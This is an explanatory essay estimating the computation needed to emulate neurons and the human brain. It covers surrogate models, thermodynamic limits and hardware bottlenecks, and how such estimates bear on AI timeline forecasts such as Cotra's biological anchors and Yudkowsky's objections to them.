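The large surrogate network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained is the best evidence that emulating a neuron takes a lot of computation. Carlsmith used the network's published design to calculate how much computation it requires, and Beniaguev thought the result looked about right. The network has seven layers of 128 units, and each unit takes in 35 milliseconds of activity from the layer below. The first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications per millisecond. The other six perform 128 × 35 × 128 each, or 3.4 million together. Every multiplication comes with an addition, so the network uses about 18 million FLOP per millisecond, or 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

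The smallest of the surrogates compared earlier, the Branch-ELM, imitated the same cell about as well with 8,104 parameters. If each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the model needs about 16,000 FLOP per millisecond. Updating and summing the fading traces at 1,278 synapses takes perhaps another 4,000, for a total of about 20 million FLOP/s.

In the last four rows of the table, the per-neuron figure is a published whole-brain total divided by 10¹¹ neurons. In the other rows, the whole-brain figure is the computation for one neuron multiplied by 86 billion.

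| Model | One neuron (FLOP/s) | Whole brain (FLOP/s) | Assumption that drives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses only | 100 to 10⁶ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Silent synapses need no computation |
| Izhikevich point neuron | 13,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | One voltage, updated every millisecond |
| Point neuron (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 3 × 10⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | A human neuron costs as much as a mouse neuron |
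| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | Ion channels matter, shape doesn't |
| Five compartments (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 4 × 10⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | A few compartments capture the dendrites |
| Small surrogate (Branch-ELM) | 2 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | Every neuron is as complex as a layer 5 pyramidal cell |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | Every short stretch of dendrite needs its own ion channels |
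| Large surrogate (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | No smaller network would do |
| Proteins as processors (Thagard) | 10¹² | 10²³ | Every protein computes, and hormones spread the results |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10⁷ concentrations per neuron, updated 10⁴ times a second |
| Tubulins as bits (Hameroff) | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ | Every change of state is a useful operation |
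| Individual molecules | 10³² | 10⁴³ | The motion of each molecule matters |

The large surrogate takes about 900 times as much computation as the small one. Before the small one existed, someone could have used the large one to argue that a brain needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The large surrogate may even do more arithmetic than the equations it imitates, which would fall near the row with 1,000 compartments. The true figure for the equations could be ten or more times higher than that, because a realistic pyramidal cell has more kinds of ion channel than the Hodgkin–Huxley model and may need shorter time steps. Carlsmith gives a far higher estimate, about 10¹³ FLOP/s per neuron, but calls it very loose. That estimate is based on a report that the surrogate ran about 2,000 times faster than the original model, and running times depend on hardware and software as well as the number of operations.

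Even the estimate in the small surrogate's row is probably too high for the whole brain. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Most of the rest are cerebellar granule cells, which a very simple model imitated well in tests by Ujfalussy and colleagues. Using the small surrogate for cortical neurons and the Izhikevich model for the others lowers the total to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

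Accounting for the measured complexity of dendrites raises the estimate to just above the top of Carlsmith's range, about 300 times what it would be if every cell were modelled as an Izhikevich neuron. This estimate covers only the timing of spikes in neurons that aren't learning. It assumes that the compartmental model behind both surrogates is accurate, and that human neurons aren't vastly harder to imitate than the rat neuron the model describes.

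### A physical limit on hidden computation

Someone could still argue that the chemistry inside neurons does far more computing than anyone has measured. Physics limits how far that argument can go. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature T. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

E = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules

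Here k is Boltzmann's constant. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. That is about 8 × 10¹⁰ per neuron. (A 2016 calculation by Sandberg, which Carlsmith quotes, gives 1.6 × 10²² for the brain, but it uses an energy per bit less than half the correct value for body temperature.)

Hameroff's estimate of 10²⁷ operations per second is far over this limit. If each operation erased a bit, the brain would give off at least 3 million watts. Thagard's estimate of 10²³ would take 300 watts, 15 times what the brain uses.

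Real neurons are also far from perfectly efficient. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues, who estimated that cells and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit of information they handle. If the whole brain were that inefficient, it could handle only about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. This range falls inside Carlsmith's, but the comparison is rough because handling a bit is not the same as performing a FLOP.

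The limit applies only to operations that lose information. A computer can in principle avoid it by working reversibly, so that its earlier states can always be reconstructed. Defenders of computation in microtubules could say that tubulins work this way, but they would then have to explain how a warm, wet cell keeps the process from leaking information into its surroundings, and how the results affect a spike.

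Landauer's principle doesn't limit how much computation a digital computer needs to simulate a brain either. Following every molecule would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s, although the brain itself runs on 20 watts. Most of the molecules' motion is random jostling that computes nothing, but a program that tracks it still has to calculate it. A FLOP also isn't equivalent to erasing one bit. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the sum erases about eight bits, so 7 × 10²¹ erasures would allow fewer than 10²¹ such additions.

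The brain's energy budget gives another reason to doubt that the large surrogate reflects what neurons do. If a brain had to perform the surrogate's 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s itself, and each operation erased eight bits, it would need at least 38 watts even with perfect efficiency, which is more than the brain uses. Carlsmith thinks the required FLOP/s are unlikely to exceed the limit this budget suggests, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A digital computer might need many operations to copy something that a cell's physics does directly.

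### Memory and communication

Storing the connections may be harder than doing the arithmetic in a brain-sized model. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections, four to record which neurons it joins and four for its current state, for a total of 8,000 terabytes. If a graphics card holds 100 gigabytes and runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, storing the connections takes 80,000 cards, while updating 86 billion Izhikevich neurons takes only 110.

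Reading the memory takes time too. A card that reads 3 terabytes per second needs 33 milliseconds to read 100 gigabytes. If the model has to read every synapse for every millisecond of simulated time, it will run at least 33 times slower than a real brain, however fast the card can multiply. Updating only the synapses that receive spikes avoids this delay, so whether the model can skip silent synapses also matters for speed.

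In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the point neuron in the table, simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. He couldn't store the connections, so his program regenerated them each time it needed them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. At 3 billion clock cycles per second for each processor, that is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ cycles, not far from the estimates for simple neurons. This method doesn't work for an emulation, because no formula can generate a particular person's connections, so the computer has to store them.

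Cards or processors also have to send one another spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom describe this as a major bottleneck, especially since each neuron connects to thousands of others that may be on different processors. One simulation of 8 million simple neurons ran within a factor of ten of real time, partly by bundling all the spikes between two processors into a single message. Electrical synapses are harder to simulate because they pass on small voltage changes continuously, so a program has to send updates even when no neuron spikes.

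In practice, a simulation can therefore need much more computing capacity than we would estimate by counting its operations. One 2006 simulation had 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom put it at 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, but this ignores that one second of activity took 5,942 seconds to run. In that time, the computer had the capacity for about 3 billion FLOP per neuron, while six Hodgkin–Huxley compartments need about 7 million FLOP per simulated second. The synapses accounted for most of the extra work, and processors don't reach their nominal speed when they are waiting for data.

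Hardware has improved enormously since then, but Zanichelli and colleagues still identify memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain, ahead of processing power.

### The cost of finding out what to simulate

In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, suggested that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre and was probably a few decades away, compared with three to eight years for a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish. It gave no figure in FLOP/s, but the middle of the table also implies about a data centre. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per card, 86 billion neurons with five compartments each would need 34,000 cards for the arithmetic alone. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion to develop and build, could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020.

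Mapping the brain would cost far more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron's wiring cost $16,500 for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because human neurons are much larger than a zebrafish larva's. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the images for a full electron-microscope map of a human brain would take up 10⁹ terabytes, about 125,000 times the memory needed to hold the connections in a finished model.

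A detailed model would also need values that the map leaves out, such as the density of each kind of ion channel in each compartment. If every neuron had 100 such values, there would be 8.6 trillion, less than a tenth of the number of synapses, which is 10¹⁴ or more. The Allen Institute expects that, even with vastly more computing power, scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

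## Whether human-level AI depends on the complexity of neurons

An AI system has to do what a brain does, but unlike an emulation, it doesn't have to copy the brain. Even so, forecasters have for decades used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted it for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), but human-level AI did not follow.

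### How the brain estimate enters a forecast

Moravec compared the brain with the hardware needed to run an AI. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train one. TAI stands for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, like Carlsmith, and used his estimate of the brain's computing power. Her main formula is:

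training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters in the model. H, the "horizon", is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. K·P^α is the number of stretches of experience, each H subjective seconds long, that training requires. In a worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

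Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She expected AI designs to be about ten times less efficient, so a comparable AI would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ stretches of experience. If each lasts nine hours, the total is 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for stretches of roughly this length.

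Suppose each neuron does a thousand times more computation than she assumed, and an AI has to match it. F and P both rise a thousandfold. A larger model needs more training, so the amount of experience rises by a factor of 1,000^0.8, or about 250. The training estimate therefore rises by a factor of about 250,000.

Cotra combined this approach with three others. The table shows her medians, based on the methods of 2020, and how a thousandfold increase for every neuron would change them.

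| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | With neurons 1,000 times costlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 20% | 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁶ |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10³⁹ |
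| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to decades | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁴³ |
| Evolution: all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴⁴ |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are too low. The genome anchor rises only a thousandfold because the size of the genome fixes the number of parameters.

How much later AI would arrive depends on how fast "effective compute" grows, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently programs use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the forecast, reports that Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year and that the real figure has been 10.7. Making up a factor of 250,000 would take about ten years at the lower rate and just over five at the higher one. These estimates assume the growth continues, but it may not, because companies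 can't keep increasing their spending this quickly for long.

Cotra's model gave a median date of 2052, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. That now looks late, as most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten. It attributes the gap mainly to algorithmic progress, the discovery of more efficient ways to train AI. Cotra expected this to improve efficiency by about 30 per cent a year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but efficiency has tripled each year. A higher estimate of the neuron's complexity would have made her date even later.

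### Counting the computation in evolution

The evolution anchor depends on worm neurons rather than human ones. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over the history of nervous systems was about as simple as a nematode, and multiplied:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ worms alive at a time × 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first number is roughly 600 million years. The last comes from the 7,500 or so synapses in *C. elegans*, at about one FLOP per synapse per second. That makes sense for synapses that are silent most of the time, but most worm neurons signal continuously with graded potentials, so even a simple model has to update their synapses many times a second. The estimates of the worm's computing needs from earlier sections give much higher totals:

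| Model of one worm | FLOP/s per worm | Total for evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 10⁴ | 10⁴¹ |
| 7,500 synapses, 2 FLOP each, 100 updates a second | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁴³ |
| 302 point neurons at 0.3 million FLOP/s | 9 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Three compartments per neuron, plus connections and peptides | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁶ |

This part of the forecast changes most if worm neurons are complicated. Cotra raises a version of the single-cell argument, noting that for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She leaves the anchor unchanged because other considerations would lower it. For example, evolution used far larger populations than a programmer would need, and whether an animal survived was often a matter of luck.

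Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the world the animals live in. The extra compute this takes could vary enormously. One shared world as simple as the game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is negligible next to the 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the worms. But if each worm needed another million FLOP/s for the soil around it, the total would rise a hundredfold. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, pointed out that an environment needing 10 per cent as much compute as the neurons wouldn't matter, while one needing 10¹⁰ times as much would make the estimate far too low.

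None of this changes the forecast much. The evolution anchor has a weight of only 10 per cent, so moving it out of reach lowers the chance of transformative AI this century by at most ten percentage points. It is also a poor guide to how much computation AI developers need. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which by Cotra's count equals 50 seconds of evolution. Evolution produced nothing comparable to a language model with that little computation, so developers clearly don't need to repeat its search at anything like the same scale. If worm neurons compute more than Cotra assumed, evolution used even more computation and the gap is larger.

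### Whether one neuron counts as a thousand

In 2021, users of an online forum argued about the paper by Beniaguev and colleagues. The first poster suggested that if it takes about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one biological neuron, forecasters might be underestimating animal brains by a factor of up to 1,000.

Another commenter replied that Cotra's method uses the brain to guess how large an artificial network must be to have similar abilities, with a wide margin of error, and doesn't assume that AI will simulate neurons. The commenter still estimated the computation needed to simulate them, guessing that the network imitating a neuron had 100,000 parameters and used each one every millisecond, or 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron. The commenter multiplied this by 10¹¹ neurons to get 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, only ten times Cotra's figure for an AI.

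The correct product is 10¹⁹. The guess was also too low. The network had about 10 million parameters, and its actual design implies more than 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. If an AI had to imitate neurons the way this network does, Cotra's estimate would be far too low, so the reply works only if an AI doesn't have to imitate them.

The commenter supported that by comparing a neuron to a falling leaf, which, like Carlsmith's hurricane, is hard to predict but isn't a powerful computer. The person who started the discussion answered that a neuron is different because it can compute many different functions of its inputs, depending on the strengths of its synapses. If it can compute more functions than an artificial neuron with the same number of inputs, a network should need fewer biological neurons than artificial ones to do the same job. They eventually agreed that the paper was only weak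 evidence for this, since it measured how hard a neuron is to imitate, not how much useful work it can do.

One technical objection was that nobody had tried the experiment in reverse, and it might also take many biological neurons to imitate one artificial neuron precisely. Another was that the ratio for a single cell might not hold for a network, because imitating a million neurons together could take far fewer than a thousand artificial units per neuron.

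Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that the useful function of a neuron is always simpler than the neuron itself. He gave the example of a transistor, which only has to be on or off in a computer chip, though even a first approximation of its physics takes three equations with 22 parameters. Byrnes expects the algorithms behind human intelligence to rely on specific, well-defined operations, which are unlikely to use every detail of how a neuron responds. He thinks this is less true of worms, which have so few neurons that they probably evolved to use every quirk of each one.

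The worm's RIA neuron, which tracks two head movements at once, fits that last point well. For cortical neurons, the best evidence of usable computation is the simulated pyramidal cell that learned 10-bit parity, although 11 artificial neurons can do that too. The person who started the discussion settled on a factor of ten per neuron as a reasonable guess. In Cotra's formula, that factor multiplies the training estimate by about 63, which is less than two years of growth at the recent rate.

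### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Yudkowsky rejects predicting when AI will arrive from the amount of computation the brain uses, whether the figure for the neuron is high or low. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, so we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs.

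In his view, the computing needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it. The requirement falls as that knowledge grows, but nobody can plot either on a graph. A forecast based on the method that needs the most computing, such as rerunning evolution, is predictably too high, because researchers will look for a method that needs less.

Yudkowsky is also confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain uses. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so the brain must do quick tasks in about 100 steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A computer can perform billions of steps one after another, and some problems take far fewer total operations that way. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires.

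The argument about steps is plausible, but it doesn't provide a number, and today's AI models also do most of their arithmetic in parallel. The argument about energy is weaker, because the energy wasted on pumping ions doesn't show that the brain's algorithms waste operations.

He would not be very surprised to learn that fast interactions involving DNA in neurons were important and computationally demanding. But he finds it absurd to think that every molecule of neurotransmitter matters to intelligence and that no simpler design could work.

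Cotra's method has held up better than Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm has replaced the one she assumed, and that a later version of her model, with corrected growth rates, predicts human-level AI in about 2030. But her biggest error was about the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph, and he was right that her forecast of 2050 was too late.

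### What networks of simple units can do

The most direct evidence comes from AI. Language models consist mainly of weighted sums and fixed functions. Their "attention" layers are somewhat more complex, since they compute from the input how strongly each word should affect the others, but nothing in these models resembles an ion channel or a dendrite.

By late 2026 the best AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that combines many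 benchmarks, scoring higher than the earlier trend predicted.

Training these models took far less computation than most of Cotra's anchors. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A reply points out that the company's largest models could still have used more.

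Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to account for later improvements. If efficiency has tripled every year for six years, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the lifetime anchor but about 30 times less than the lowest median for the brain-sized networks.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32, so Grok 4's training used 500 times as much. If neurons do a thousand times more computation than that, the brain's total is 10²⁷ FLOP and Grok 4's training used half as much. So the more computation someone attributes to neurons, the more efficient AI looks by comparison. For mathematics and programming at least, networks of simple units don't seem to need whatever extra computation neurons perform.

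### Where complex neurons might still matter

AI models may be compensating for simple units by training on enormous amounts of data. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, whereas professional players need a few years. If dendrites help neurons to learn, as von Hünerbein and colleagues propose, they could partly explain why people need so much less data. But evolution may also have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language, and the brain may have a better learning rule. Nobody has shown how much each factor contributes.

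Brains also use far less power than AI data centres. The largest known one has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, enough to power 55 million brains, though it serves a great many users, so the figures don't compare one mind with another. The brain's efficiency may come more from its hardware than from the complexity of its neurons, because it stores memories where it uses them and most of its synapses are inactive at any moment.

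We also can't infer much about bodily skill from mathematics and programming. In 2021 Yudkowsky used the spider as an example of an animal whose agility and vision computers had not matched, despite having plenty of computing power. That suggests the obstacle was a lack of know-how rather than of computing power, but some physical skills could still depend on more complex neurons.

### Giving artificial neurons dendrites

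In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi built richer units into artificial networks to test directly whether such units help. Each unit has several branches, and each branch receives only a small part of the image and passes its result through its own nonlinear function. Using standard sets of small images, such as the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, they compared these networks with ordinary ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below.

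The dendritic networks matched or beat the ordinary ones with far fewer parameters, and were less prone to overfitting (memorising the training examples instead of learning a general rule). Most units in the dendritic networks responded to several kinds of object, while those in the ordinary networks tended to specialise in one.

Most of the saving in weights comes from leaving out connections, which a designer can do without making any unit more complicated. Suppose that 128 units have 16 branches each, or 2,048 in all, and that each branch receives 16 of an image's 784 pixels. The network then needs about 33,000 weights from pixels to branches and 2,048 from branches to units. If every pixel connected to every branch and every branch to every unit, it would need about 1.9 million.

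The results are encouraging for small networks, but they don't show that dendrites would improve a large language model. The ordinary networks in the comparison were also much simpler than the best image-recognition systems. If dendrites did help at scale, AI developers would have good reason to adopt them. That would make AI cheaper, which is the opposite of what the strong conclusion about neurons predicts.

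### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of emulation

Emulating a brain may require modelling complexity that an AI developer can ignore. Yudkowsky accepts that copying a particular person might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in detail, even though building an intelligent machine would not.

Carlsmith consulted OpenWorm's co-founder Stephen Larson, who says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* that very simple neuron models are unlikely to be enough to describe how the worm processes information. He thinks anyone who wants to leave out a detail should have to show that it doesn't matter, and that estimates should assume the worst case until then. For example, a simple network can reproduce the worm's forward crawling, but it has to be retrained before it can crawl backwards, and even then it may not change direction for the same reasons as a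 real worm. An emulation with these flaws would be a failure, even though they would matter little in a robot.

Carlsmith asked whether it mattered that small artificial networks can learn to run or wrestle. Larson conceded that the worm's 302 neurons might do little computation that affects its behaviour. That concession is consistent with his caution, because a cell can be hard to copy even if it does little useful computation.

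Larson's worst-case rule is reasonable for an emulation, which has to get the details right, but not for AI, which can succeed by a different route. The same goes for forecasts based on the worm, such as Kaufman's from 2011. Fifteen years later, no one has emulated the worm, while AI has gone from struggling to label photographs to proving theorems. Slow progress on the worm was a poor guide to progress in AI, although it may still be a good guide to progress in emulation, which Asterisk calls a long way off for humans.

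Progress in AI could also make emulation possible sooner. Cotra lists whole brain emulation among the technologies that transformative AI might help develop, so the date of the first emulation may depend on progress in AI much more than the reverse.
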